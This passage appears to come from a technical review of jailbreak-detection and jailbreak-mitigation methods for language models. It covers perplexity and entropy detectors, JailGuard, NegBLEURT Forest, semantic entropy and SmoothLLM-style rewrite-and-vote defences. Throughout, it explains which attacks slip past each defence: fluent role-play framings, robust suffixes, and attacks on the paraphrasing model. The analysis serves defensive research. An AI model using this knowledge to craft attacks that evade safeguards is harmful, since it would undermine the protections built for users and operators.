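In the main test, Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the threshold using examples of the same five attack methods the detector was then tested on. They also set the threshold with one method left out, then tested the detector on that method and the harmless prompts. With k = 0, the average F1 fell to between 0.45 and 0.49, depending on how many methods they included. Windowed perplexity scored between 0.47 and 0.51.

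Much of this steep drop in F1 may come from the smaller number of attacks. A check that catches 85% of attacks and flags 22% of harmless prompts has an F1 of 0.82 on 1,012 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts. With 200 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts, its F1 is 0.57. The AUROC, which does not depend on this balance, stayed high. The detector could still rank unfamiliar attacks above most harmless prompts, although its threshold did not always separate the two well.

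CPD Online's advantage over windowed perplexity disappeared. The comparison was slightly unfair to CPD Online, because the researchers picked the best window size after seeing each result. They also report a small advantage for CPD Online with k = −0.5, which lets the sum grow even when entropy is slightly below the baseline, but this setting is outside the standard method and they do not use it for their main results. For a previously unseen attack, the evidence does not favour either detector.

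### Deciding when to call a guard model

A detector with many false alarms can still save work if flagging a prompt only triggers a more careful check. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used CPD Online to choose which prompts to send to LLaMA Guard, a guard model that took about half a second per prompt. Their test stream had 17,297 prompts, of which 724 (4.2%) were attacks. The combined system flagged a prompt only if both CPD Online and LLaMA Guard flagged it.

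At the threshold with the highest F1, the detector avoided 22% of the calls to the first version of LLaMA Guard and 17% of the calls to the second. Raising the threshold as far as possible without changing the F1 in its second decimal place increased these shares to 42% and 34%. Windowed perplexity, with its threshold set by the same rule, avoided 18% and 14%. With the first version of LLaMA Guard, the higher threshold raised precision from 0.77 to 0.81 but lowered recall from 0.85 to 0.82, so the system missed roughly 20 more attacks.

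Those losses could be larger in practice, because every attack in the stream had an optimised suffix. A request for help with embezzlement presented as a scene for a novel might cause no sustained rise in entropy, in which case it would never reach the guard. A guard that checks everything might at least detect it. The savings therefore apply to a service that has other protection against phrasing attacks or does not expect them.

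### Predictability and meaning

All these scores come from a model's predictions of the next token, and text can be predictable without making sense. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example of the difference between predictability and meaning. GPT-2 gave "This film is good" a perplexity of 137, "This film is bad" 237, and "This film is goodd" 1,045. The typo raised the perplexity far more than changing "good" to "bad" did, even though it left the meaning intact.

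Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested 35 language models on pairs of sentences that differed in one word. The models usually gave a higher probability to a doctor discovering the cure for a disease than to a stamp discovering it. They did much worse when the possible event was unusual and the impossible one used a related word, as in a pair where a car gets a parking ticket from either an explorer or a brake. On pairs like this, every model gave the impossible sentence a higher probability at least half the time.

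Larger models were often worse than smaller ones. Michaelov and colleagues tested only models without instruction tuning, and they compared probabilities instead of asking the models questions. A chat model might well explain, if asked, that brakes cannot issue tickets. But a perplexity filter uses only probabilities, and a model can assign a higher probability to a nonsensical sentence made of related words than to a sensible one with an unexpected word.

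Predictability is related to meaning. In *Shades of Zero* (2025), events that people rated as less likely generally had higher surprise scores, but the scores did not distinguish impossible events from inconceivable ones. Perplexity reflects a mixture of spelling, grammar, familiarity of topic and plausibility, and a high score does not show which of these raised it. An attack written in correct, plausible prose on a familiar topic does not raise the score. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a perplexity filter never flagged fluent jailbreaks.

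A model's middle layers may contain more relevant information than its final predictions. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) converted the internal numbers at several layers into next-token probabilities, as if the model had stopped there, and calculated the entropy at each token. They compared harmful requests with harmless prompts on three open models. A prompt's average entropy did little to distinguish the two kinds. Whether entropy tended to rise or fall from the start of the prompt to the end distinguished them better. This trend was most informative in the middle layers and less so at the last layer, the only one CPD Online uses. That is consistent with CPD Online's failure to react to the harmful requests in its own test.

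Harmful requests were associated with falling entropy in Llama and Qwen but with rising entropy in Gemma, so a defender would need labelled examples to find the direction of the trend for each model. Nikolenko and colleagues did not check whether any of the prompts got a harmful answer. Harmless prompts were harder to separate from harmful ones when they were written in a similar style, so the trend may partly reflect how people phrase such requests.

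## Can an attack be detected because the answers change in meaning when the prompt is altered?

Text-probability checks use only the prompt, so a fluent attack can pass them. Answer-consistency checks flag a prompt if the model's answers to several altered versions of it differ in meaning. They assume that small changes disrupt attacks more often than ordinary requests. The method comes from work on factual errors, where researchers had already found that a model can make the same mistake every time.

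### Agreement as a sign of truth

Some checks for false answers ask a model the same question repeatedly and treat disagreement among its answers as a warning. The model should give the same answer each time if it has learned the fact, but its answers may vary if it hasn't. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "consistency hypothesis" for the underlying assumption that agreement among answers can be used as a proxy for confidence.

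*SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) showed that repeating a question misses some errors that rewording it exposes. In the paper's example, a model says three times that 3691, a prime number, is not prime. It gives the factors as 7 and 13 twice and as 7 and 19 once. When asked whether 3691 can only be divided by 1 and 3691, the same model answers correctly.

The SAC3 program asks a language model for ten rewordings of a question and discards any whose meaning has changed. The model under test answers the rest. A language model then judges whether each new question and answer, taken together, mean the same as the original question and answer. It has to compare pairs because "no" to "Is 3691 prime?" agrees with "yes" to "Does 3691 have other factors?" The score is

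inconsistency = number of pairs that disagree with the original ∕ number of pairs

so if eight of ten pairs disagree, the score is 0.8. The program can also put the questions to a second model and add its disagreements to the score.

On questions about prime numbers, rewording gave an AUROC of 0.994, compared with 0.659 for repeating the question. But every number in the test was prime and every false answer was "no", so a model inclined to say yes to the rewordings would have scored well without knowing any arithmetic. On two sets of general-knowledge questions, rewording improved the AUROC less, from 0.742 to 0.813 on one and from 0.705 to 0.772 on the other.

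*SAC3* calls self-consistency "neither necessary nor sufficient" for establishing that an answer is true. A model can repeat a false answer, or answer correctly once and wrongly on later attempts. Consistency checks for attacks have the same two weaknesses. A successful jailbreak may also produce an accurate answer, so defenders usually hope to find that the model complies with some versions of the prompt and refuses others.

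### How JailGuard compares eight answers

JailGuard is by a different group, also Zhang and colleagues, and its final version appeared in an ACM journal in 2025. It creates eight altered versions of a prompt and compares the eight answers with one another, without a trusted original answer as a reference.

For text, Zhang and colleagues built eight kinds of alteration. Four change characters by replacing them, deleting them, inserting a marker, or adding punctuation at random. A fifth swaps words for synonyms, and a sixth translates the prompt into a random language and back. The last two also replace or insert characters, but concentrate on the sentences that seem most important. To find these, the program counts how often each word occurs, adds up the counts for each sentence, and picks the three sentences with the highest totals. It alters characters there at five times the usual rate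 (2.5% instead of 0.5%). Long role-play attacks tend to repeat a character's name and rules, so many of the changes fall on the instructions that make the attack work.

By default, JailGuard picks the alteration for each version at random, with a 52% chance of targeted insertion, a 24% chance of punctuation and a 24% chance of translation. The protected model then answers all eight versions.

The program turns each answer into an embedding by averaging the embeddings of its words. It measures how alike two answers are by the cosine similarity of their embeddings a and b:

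similarity = (a · b) ∕ (length of a × length of b)

A value of 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction. The eight answers give a grid of 64 similarities, in which each row shows how one answer relates to all eight, including itself. The program divides every row by its total, so that the entries add up to 1 like a set of probabilities. It then compares rows i and j by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

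D(i, j) = Σ Qᵢ(k) ln[Qᵢ(k) ∕ Qⱼ(k)]

where Qᵢ(k) is entry k of row i after the division. The divergence is 0 if the rows are identical. If any pair of rows reaches 0.02, JailGuard flags the prompt.

Suppose a user asks which planet is the largest, all eight versions of the prompt produce a sentence about Jupiter, and any two answers have a similarity of 0.98. Each row contains one 1 and seven entries of 0.98, which become 0.127 and 0.125 after the division. The rows are almost the same, and the divergence between any two rows is about 0.00005.

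Suppose another user hides a request about embezzlement in a role-play. Five versions of the prompt get a compliant answer and three get a refusal. For simplicity, assume the answers within each group are identical and the similarity between the groups is 0.6. Each compliant answer's row then adds up to 5 + 3 × 0.6 = 6.8, and each refusal's row to 3 + 5 × 0.6 = 6.

| Row after division | Entry for each of the 5 compliant answers | Entry for each of the 3 refusals |
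|---|---|---|
| Compliant answer | 0.147 | 0.088 |
| Refusal | 0.100 | 0.167 |

The divergence of the first row from the second is

5 × 0.147 × ln(0.147 ∕ 0.100) + 3 × 0.088 × ln(0.088 ∕ 0.167) ≈ 0.115

which is well above the threshold. But the result depends heavily on how different a refusal looks to the embedding. If the similarity between the groups were 0.85, the divergence would be about 0.012, and the attack would pass.

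Zhang and colleagues report divergences of 1.12, 0.22 and 0.05 for three real attacks, including the hijacked spam filter described earlier. A harmless request to write code for a fake chatbot produced values between 0.002 and 0.013. Other detectors had wrongly flagged that request as an attack because of the word "fake".

If the model refuses all eight versions, the answers are alike and the divergence is close to 0. JailGuard therefore has a separate rule that flags a prompt whenever every answer contains a stock refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry".

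### What JailGuard caught

Zhang and colleagues tested JailGuard on 15 types of attack, 12 in text and three in images. The text collection had 2,000 jailbreaks, 2,000 hijacked tasks and 6,000 harmless prompts. The researchers included only attacks that had succeeded against GPT-3.5, and people checked the jailbreaks by hand. One method produced 300 attempted jailbreaks, of which only two passed.

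JailGuard classified 86.14% of the text prompts correctly, catching 86.1% of the attacks and passing 86.2% of the harmless prompts. The best competing method, a version of the rewrite-and-vote defence SmoothLLM, classified 74.3% correctly. On images, with the model MiniGPT-4, JailGuard's accuracy was 82.9%.

These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the threshold and the mix of alterations using 70% of the collection, then reported results on all of it. They also warn that the settings are specific to the model and may work less well on new kinds of attack. A false positive rate of nearly 14% would be a serious problem for a service where attacks are rare.

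The results depended heavily on how the prompt was altered. The false positive rates in this table are calculated from the precision and recall that Zhang and colleagues published.

| Alteration | Attacks caught (%) | Harmless prompts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random punctuation | 65.7 | 8.1 |
| Targeted insertion | 79.2 | 11.6 |
| Translation and back | 83.4 | 20.7 |
| Synonyms | 79.3 | 27.5 |
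| Default mix | 86.1 | 13.8 |

Changing a prompt's punctuation disturbs it little, so most answers to harmless prompts stay the same, but many long role-play attacks still work. Translation breaks about 90% of the jailbreaks that use ready-made templates, but it can change the meaning of a harmless question. Replacing words with synonyms damages harmless prompts the most, which fits the evidence that it lowers models' exam scores. Combining the three alterations works better here than using any one of them, but most of the combination's errors were on prompts that one alteration alone would have classified correctly.

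Comparing the answers catches attacks that a search for refusal phrases misses. When the researchers kept JailGuard's altered prompts but looked only for refusals, deciding by majority, the share of attacks caught fell from 86.1% to 41.8%. Many of the missed attacks were hijacked tasks, where the answers can conflict even if the model never refuses. For example, a spam filter might answer "spam" for one version of an email and "not spam" for the next.

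A stronger model might make the method work better. On 100 attacks, using GPT-4o instead of GPT-3.5 raised the detection rate by 2 to 13 points, depending on the alteration. But this test included no harmless prompts, and the attacks had been chosen because they worked on GPT-3.5. JailGuard counts a prompt as an attack when the model refuses every version of it, so some of the added detections may be attacks that GPT-4o refused outright.

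### Four versions or eight?

Each extra version requires another answer from the model, so Zhang and colleagues tried between two and 32 versions on a sample of 1,000 text prompts. With the default mix of alterations, the share of attacks caught rose from 66% with two versions to 100% with 32. But for most alterations, overall accuracy peaked between six and 14 versions and then fell, because harmless prompts also had more chances to produce an unusual answer.

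JailGuard flags a prompt if any two answers diverge enough, and the number of pairs grows quickly, from six with four answers to 28 with eight and 496 with 32. One harmless question in the test asked whether Antarctica is at the North Pole or the South Pole. More than 70% of the versions got nearly the same sentence as an answer, but with enough versions, a few answers made the same point in very different words. This raised the divergence to 0.11, about the same as in the invented embezzlement attack.

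Reducing the number of altered versions from eight to four lowered accuracy only slightly, and JailGuard still did better than SmoothLLM's best result with any number of copies, which was 76.9% on this sample. The researchers recommend eight versions by default and four to six where computing power is limited. With fewer versions, the attacks JailGuard is most likely to miss are those that only occasionally fail, because such an attack may succeed on all four versions when it would have failed on one of eight.

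### Why "can" and "cannot" look alike

JailGuard's threshold relies on the embedding to separate a refusal from a compliant answer. Embeddings usually capture topic well but often miss the word "not". *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives the example of "I go to school" and "I do not go to school", which contradict each other but have embeddings with high cosine similarity. The paper treats this as a continuing problem for embedding encoders.

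Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested nine embedding models on a headline reporting that polar bear DNA may help fight obesity. The headline was compared with its negation and with a paraphrase, about a polar bear study that may boost the fight against obesity, which people had rated as almost identical in meaning. In eight models, the original was closer to the negation than to the paraphrase. In one of these, the similarity was 0.82 for the paraphrase and 0.94 for the negation. In the ninth model, both were 0.95.

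That example is worse than average. When Cao repeated the comparison on many sentence pairs, the models ranked a very close paraphrase above the negation 77% of the time. With looser paraphrases, which people had rated between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the models ranked the negation higher about 52% of the time. The models seemed to give more weight to a sentence's topic and grammar than to whether it affirmed or denied something.

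A refusal such as "I cannot explain how to file fake expense reports" could therefore look much like the first line of an answer that explains it. The problem is probably less severe in full answers, since a compliant answer usually includes instructions that a refusal lacks. JailGuard caught most attacks with simple averaged word embeddings, and switching to either of two larger embedding models changed its average accuracy by less than two points. But refusals and compliant answers are harder to distinguish by their embeddings when the answers are short or the refusal repeats the request in detail.

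One remedy is to train a scoring program on negations. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, started from BLEURT, which scores how well a sentence matches a reference. One version of BLEURT had given a sentence a fairly high score of 0.67 even though it negated the reference. The researchers wrote a rule-based tool that adds or removes negations, such as by turning "I will be there" into "I won't be there". They used it to help build a set of sentence pairs, with a target score of 0 for negated pairs and 1 for paraphrases, and trained a small BLEURT model on these pairs and human-rated translations.

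The resulting program, NegBLEURT, had a sensitivity to negation of 0.93 on a test of translation errors, compared with 0.15 for the standard version. Part of that gap is a difference in scale, because NegBLEURT was also about twice as sensitive to completely unrelated sentences (1.64 against 0.81). The improvement is still large after adjusting for scale: sensitivity to negation was 57% of sensitivity to unrelated sentences in NegBLEURT, compared with 19% in the standard version.

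### Comparing an answer with known refusals

In *NegBLEURT Forest*, Sleem, Francois and colleagues (2025) used this score to look for jailbreaks. They took 161 harmful prompts from two public collections and checked by hand which ones worked, because many of the prompts listed as successful in the larger collection did not reliably produce a jailbreak. They then altered the prompts by inserting, replacing or swapping text, and compared ten answers at a time.

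Their measure of agreement averages each answer's similarity to the other nine and takes the highest average. Suppose any pair of refusals has a similarity of 0.9, any pair of compliant answers also has 0.9, and a refusal paired with a compliant answer has 0. Ten refusals give a value of 0.9. With five refusals and five compliant answers, each answer matches four of the other nine, so the value is 4 × 0.9 ∕ 9 = 0.4.

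Sleem and colleagues could not separate successful attacks from failed ones using cosine similarity because the values overlapped too much. NegBLEURT separated them better, but the groups overlapped again when the prompts were heavily altered. No similarity score can show whether the model complied or refused, since ten compliant answers would score 0.9, just as ten refusals do.

The detector that Sleem and colleagues built from these findings avoids this blind spot by comparing an answer with about 50 typical refusals instead of with other answers. Because it needs only one answer to the prompt, it is not really an answer-consistency check. It works in four steps.

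1. A classifier labels each sentence of the answer as refusal, apology or information. The program keeps the sentence that most strongly expresses refusal or apology, or the first sentence if there is none, and trims it if it is too long.
2. The program computes an embedding of that sentence and its similarity to the centre of the refusals' embeddings.
3. NegBLEURT scores the sentence against every reference refusal.
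4. An algorithm called Isolation Forest uses all these numbers to decide whether the sentence is an outlier among the refusals.

Isolation Forest repeatedly picks one of the numbers at random and splits the items at a random value. An unusual item tends to be alone after a few splits. If 50 refusals have similarities between 0.8 and 1.0 and a new answer has 0.1, a random cut between the lowest and highest values has a 78% chance of isolating the new answer.

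The table gives F1 scores on the original 161 prompts for Sleem and colleagues' detector and the four methods they compared it with.

| Method | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| NegBLEURT Forest | 0.899 | 0.890 |
| Smoothing classifier, modelled on SmoothLLM | 0.171 | 0.985 |
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.165 | 0.836 |
| Perplexity | 0.292 | 0.640 |
| JailGuard | 0.145 | 0.575 |

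NegBLEURT Forest caught every successful attack on both models. Its published precision and accuracy imply that it also flagged nearly a fifth of the failed attacks on each model (16 or 17). The smoothing classifier was better on Gemma but almost useless on Llama, so the main advantage of NegBLEURT Forest in this test is that it performed consistently on both models.

JailGuard's scores are far below the 86% of attacks it caught in its own test. On Llama, it caught only 8% of successful attacks. Sleem and colleagues acknowledge that JailGuard is hard to reproduce because details are missing and the thresholds are unclear, and its developers had set the threshold for GPT-3.5. The comparison may also have left out JailGuard's rule for flagging prompts that are consistently refused, since it flagged only about 29 of the 161 prompts on Gemma, far fewer than one would expect with that rule in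 place. The low scores are therefore stronger evidence that JailGuard's settings don't work well on other models than that its basic idea fails.

Sleem and colleagues also report results after altering a quarter of each prompt. When they swapped text, the smoothing classifier's F1 on Gemma fell from 0.985 to 0.515, while NegBLEURT Forest scored 0.881. However, the published rates are consistent with 84 successful attacks in the figures for NegBLEURT Forest and 36 in those for the other methods. The detectors therefore seem to have been tested on different answers or labels, and F1 tends to be higher when more of the test cases are attacks. The comparisons on the original prompts are more trustworthy because the implied numbers of successful attacks nearly match.

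The negation-aware score seems to matter. On a combined set of original and altered prompts, removing it lowered F1 from 0.869 to 0.762 on Llama and from 0.868 to 0.767 on Gemma. Halving the list of reference refusals lowered F1 to 0.759 on Llama but raised it slightly to 0.879 on Gemma. The method depends on having examples of how a particular model refuses, and models refuse in different ways.

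Isolation Forest requires an expected share of outliers, although the paper presents the detector as needing no predefined threshold. Sleem and colleagues set this share to 1 ∕ (N + 1), where N is the number of reference refusals. With 50 references, this is about 2%, or one outlier among 51 texts. The user doesn't have to pick a similarity value, but the setting still determines how unusual an answer must be to count as an outlier. The result also depends on the reference list, because adding one unusual refusal could lead the algorithm to pick that refusal as the outlier and miss a jailbreak.

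All 161 prompts were harmful, which limits the results more than the choice of threshold does. The detector flags answers that do not look like refusals, and good answers to harmless questions fit that description. For example, "Jupiter is the largest planet" would probably stand out among 50 apologies. As tested, NegBLEURT Forest can detect whether a model has refused a request already known to be harmful. This is useful for measuring attack success, but a public service would first need another way to identify harmful requests.

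### When every answer agrees

An answer-consistency check can only detect an attack that sometimes works and sometimes fails. Let q be the share of altered versions on which an attack succeeds. If the versions succeed or fail independently, the chance that N of them produce a mixture of outcomes is

1 − qᴺ − (1 − q)ᴺ

| Share of versions on which the attack works | Chance of a mixture, four versions | Chance of a mixture, eight versions |
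|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 95% | 19% | 34% |
| 70% | 75% | 94% |
| 50% | 88% | 99% |
| 5% | 19% | 34% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

The check works best on attacks that succeed on about half of the altered prompts. It cannot distinguish an attack that succeeds on all of them from a harmless question with a stable answer. An attacker who refines a prompt until it still works after small changes therefore makes it both more useful and harder to detect.

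Zhang and colleagues found attacks of this kind among those JailGuard missed. One asked for help with a story in which someone had to carry valuables across a border without arousing suspicion. The model treated this as an ordinary writing request and tended to answer it, so changing characters or punctuation in the prompt did little to change the meaning of the answer. An attack that falsely claimed permission could go undetected for the same reason. JailGuard's high detection rate suggests that many of the attacks in its collection were brittle, but it does not show how common brittle attacks are among those people use.

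At the other end of the table, the model refuses every version of the prompt. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a test in which this was the main problem. As part of an experiment in automated research, AI agents designed and ran the study and wrote most of the paper on it, *The Consistency Confound*. Their hypothesis was that a jailbreak would produce mixed answers because the model's safety training would conflict with its tendency to follow instructions.

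The agents measured the mix of refusals and compliant answers by *semantic entropy*, which groups several answers by meaning and calculates the entropy from each group's share. Five refusals form one group and score 0. Three refusals and two compliant answers form two groups and score 0.67. In tests on Llama and Qwen models with two collections of harmful prompts, semantic entropy missed between 85% and 98% of the prompts, and simpler measures of variation did better. In 73% to 97% of the misses, the model had refused consistently in stock wording.

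Such a miss does no direct harm, because the model has refused anyway. But a low score cannot show that a request is harmless, and better safety training makes the score less informative because refusals become more uniform. The evidence is narrow. Reviewers pointed out that the study used one variant of semantic entropy and few models. It grouped answers by their embeddings, so the negation problem may have caused some misses by putting refusals and compliant answers in the same group. It also compared answers sampled from the same prompt, whereas JailGuard alters the prompt.

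JailGuard's rule for unanimous refusals would catch many of the prompts that semantic entropy missed. But the rule detects them from the words of the refusal rather than from the consistency score, and it would also flag a harmless question that the model wrongly refuses every time. Disagreement between answers doesn't always indicate an attack either. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) notes that a defended model can make contradictory decisions on nearly equivalent safe prompts.

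*DoubtProbe* (2026) reconstructs the request and compares the reconstruction with the original prompt, which may avoid part of the difficulty of comparing answers. This could expose a prompt that hides its request in a misleading structure, even if the model would have complied with every version. It is less likely to expose a plainly worded request with a false reason attached, because an accurate reconstruction would contain the same false reason.

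## Does answering reworded copies of a prompt remove the attack?

Like an answer-consistency check, a rewrite-and-vote defence alters a prompt several times and answers every copy, but it then returns an answer from the majority. The alterations must break an attack on about half of the copies or more for the defence to work. If an attack works on seven of ten copies, a consistency check can detect the three refusals, but a vote returns the harmful answer.

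### Changing characters and counting votes

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) based *SmoothLLM* on the fragility of adversarial suffixes. In their tests, GCG suffixes worked on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama 2. Randomly changing a tenth of the characters in each suffix lowered the success rate to below 1% for some kinds of edit. A defender doesn't know whether a prompt contains a suffix or where it starts, so SmoothLLM edits the whole prompt.

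The program makes N copies of the prompt, often ten, and alters a fixed percentage of the characters in each. It can insert random characters, replace scattered ones, or overwrite one continuous stretch. The model answers every copy, and a judge program labels each answer as a jailbreak or not. The system then returns a randomly chosen answer from the larger group. If the groups are tied, it returns a safe answer.

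Let α be the probability that the edits to one copy break the attack. If the copies succeed or fail independently, the chance that the vote is safe is

P(safe) = Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ

where t runs from N ∕ 2 (rounded up) to N, and C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies, at least five must be safe.

| Chance that one copy breaks the attack (α) | Chance of a safe vote, 10 copies | Chance of a safe vote, 20 copies |
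|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.623 | 0.588 |
| 0.3 | 0.150 | 0.048 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | less than 0.001 |

Voting makes the more common outcome more likely, so it helps the defender if most copies break the attack and the attacker if most don't. At α = 0.3, for example, a single altered copy would be safe 30% of the time, twice as often as a vote of ten copies.

### What SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes

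Robey and colleagues turn this formula into a guarantee by assuming that a suffix is *k-unstable*, meaning that the attack fails if at least k characters of the suffix change and works if fewer do. Then α is the probability that random edits change at least k characters of the suffix.

The prompts in the Llama 2 test averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Altering 10% of such a prompt changes 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If eight changes to the suffix are enough to break the attack, α is about 0.8 and the vote is nearly always safe. If it takes 12, α is about 0.1 and the vote nearly always fails. The result therefore depends on small differences in k, the number of changes needed, and nobody knows k for an attack they have not seen. A phrasing attack may have no suffix at all, and a role-play can survive many typos as long as the model can still read it.

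Even GCG suffixes do not meet the assumption exactly. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, changed more and more characters in suffixes for Llama 2 and Vicuna. The attack success rate fell steeply at first and then levelled off above zero. For scattered replacements on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

success rate ≈ 0.292 e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

which gives about 4% after six changes and never goes below 1.3%. They propose a weaker assumption, that after k changes the attack still works with a probability of at most ε. In their worked example, k is 6 and ε is 0.05.

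This is more realistic, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate ε from an average over many suffixes, while the guarantee concerns a single suffix. An average of 5% could mean that every suffix works on one altered copy in 20, so a vote would almost always be safe. It could also mean that one suffix in 20 works on every copy, and voting would not stop that suffix. They also tested only models with 7 billion parameters. A defender would have to measure the curve again for each new kind of attack.

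### SmoothLLM's results and its judge

With more than six copies and scattered replacements, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2. Even two copies lowered it from 98% to 14% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3% on Llama 2. The defence was less effective against PAIR's fluent attacks, cutting their success rate by about half on Vicuna and GPT-4, but by much more on GPT-3.5.

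The edits also worsened the models' answers to harmless prompts. On PIQA, a test of practical reasoning about everyday objects, changing 5% of the characters and voting over 20 copies lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3% and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%. Heavier editing caused larger losses on an instruction-following test.

The outcome also depends on the judge. When Robey and colleagues edited prompts heavily, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words. Some judges count this as a jailbreak because it contains no refusal. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that SmoothLLM worked better with LLaMA Guard as the judge than with a program that searched for refusal phrases. The LLaMA Guard version needs about ten passes through a model as well as the guard. But a guard model that recognises harmful answers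 could check just the answer to the original prompt, so it is unclear how much the voting adds.

### Paraphrasing the prompt once

A paraphrase should damage ordinary prompts less than random characters do. Besides their perplexity filter, Jain and colleagues tested a defence in which ChatGPT paraphrases each prompt once and the protected model answers that single copy, with no vote. The table shows how often three open models complied with harmful requests.

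| Model | Plain request (%) | With GCG suffix (%) | With GCG suffix, then paraphrased (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5 | 79 | 5 |
| Guanaco-7B | 31 | 96 | 33 |
| Alpaca-7B | 95 | 96 | 88 |

When ChatGPT paraphrased the prompts, it usually dropped the adversarial suffix and kept the request, so each model behaved roughly as it normally would. This protected Vicuna, because it refused most plain requests. Alpaca complied with nearly all of them, so removing the suffix did not make it refuse. The attack success rate on Alpaca fell slightly because ChatGPT sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful prompt and returned an apology instead.

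Paraphrasing harmless instructions lowered the quality of answers by about 10% on Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% on Guanaco. Occasionally, ChatGPT answered an instruction instead of paraphrasing it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information.

An attacker can also target the paraphrasing model. Jain and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-Chat as the paraphraser and found a prompt that made it reproduce all ten tokens of a chosen attack string. Their search requires the paraphraser's weights, so it would be much harder against a paraphraser that the defender keeps private.

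A milder alteration leaves the text unchanged but splits some tokens into smaller pieces, so that "studying" becomes "study" and "ing". This lowered GCG's success rate to 52% on Vicuna and Guanaco, but did not lower it on Falcon. It also made Vicuna slightly more likely to comply with plain harmful requests, perhaps because its safety training mostly used normally split text.

### Seven kinds of rewriting

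Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, combined rewriting with voting. Their defence, known as semantic smoothing, has the protected model rewrite the prompt in seven ways:

- correct the spelling and grammar
- put the verbs into the past tense
- replace verbs and nouns with synonyms
- translate the prompt into French
- summarise it
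- paraphrase it
- reformat it under headings

The system makes ten rewritten copies, answers each one and takes a vote among the answers, as SmoothLLM does. It can use one kind of rewriting for all ten copies, pick at random, or select with a small neural network. This network, the *policy*, takes the prompt's embedding as input and assigns a probability to each kind of rewriting. Training rewarded the policy when the chosen rewriting led the model to refuse an attack or answer a harmless prompt correctly, and penalized it otherwise.

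The best way to reword a prompt depends on the prompt. Correcting the spelling changes much of a gibberish suffix but almost nothing in a fluent attack. In one of the paper's examples, a question about poisoning someone is part of a detective's investigation. Vicuna answered a paraphrase that kept the detective but refused a summary that stated the question more directly.

The table gives results on Vicuna-13B for 50 harmful requests, so each request counts for two percentage points. AutoDAN here is the method that evolves handwritten jailbreaks. The second-to-last column shows the share of harmless instructions whose exact requirements the model met, such as writing only in lower case. The last column shows the share of its answers to general instructions that GPT-4 preferred to an older model's.

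| Defence | GCG success (%) | PAIR success (%) | AutoDAN success (%) | Instructions followed (%) | Answers preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 46.8 | 86.9 |
| SmoothLLM, scattered replacements | 0 | 46 | 56 | 18.7 | 58.7 |
| One paraphrase by GPT-3.5 | 20 | 36 | 50 | 29.8 | 72.2 |
| Ten paraphrases and a vote | 12 | 40 | 52 | 40.7 | 76.0 |
| Ten summaries and a vote | 4 | 28 | 28 | 29.1 | 63.1 |
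| Random choice among the seven | 8 | 44 | 44 | 30.7 | 68.2 |
| Learned policy | 2 | 20 | 26 | 44.2 | 84.4 |

Ten paraphrases did no better than one against the two fluent attacks. The formula predicts this result for an attack whose meaning survives rewriting, but this is not a clean test of voting because different models wrote the paraphrases. Summaries worked better, perhaps because they removed more of the framing. They also removed details that harmless prompts needed, and the share of instructions followed fell from 46.8% to 29.1%.

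The learned policy avoided most of that loss. It favoured summaries and reformatting for attacks, and spelling correction and past tense, which change little, for harmless prompts. It had therefore partly learned to tell the two apart, which accounts for part of its advantage. The training set included other GCG, PAIR and instruction-following prompts, so most of the test prompts were of kinds the policy had already seen. AutoDAN was not in the training set, and the policy still reduced its success rate to 26%. But if the policy mistook a new attack for an ordinary prompt, it would probably choose a light rewriting such as spelling correction, which on its own left PAIR with a success rate of 52%.

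On GPT-3.5, the policy lowered PAIR's success rate from 92% to 28% and AutoDAN's from 58% to zero, with little effect on harmless prompts. On Llama-2-7B, it stopped every GCG and AutoDAN attack, but PAIR still succeeded 24% of the time, and the share of instructions followed on harmless prompts dropped from 44.7% to 31.1%.

### How rewriting makes a suffix coherent

Ji and colleagues also measured how rewriting affected the coherence of GCG prompts. They calculated perplexity with Vicuna-13B and asked GPT-3.5 to rate coherence from 1 to 5.

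| Text | Perplexity | Rated coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request without a suffix | 2.95 | 4.4 |
| With GCG suffix | 8.29 | 2.1 |
| Spelling corrected | 4.85 | 3.3 |
| Past tense | 4.86 | 3.2 |
| Synonyms | 5.21 | 3.4 |
| Translated | 3.89 | 2.9 |
| Reformatted | 3.01 | 3.2 |
| Paraphrased | 3.42 | 3.5 |
| Summarised | 3.50 | 3.4 |

The perplexity figures are probably logarithms, since other researchers found that most GCG prompts score above 1,000. If so, the attacked prompts had a perplexity of about 4,000 and the paraphrased ones about 31, close to the 19 of the plain requests. A perplexity filter would then be unlikely to flag the paraphrases, although they would still contain the requests for harmful help.

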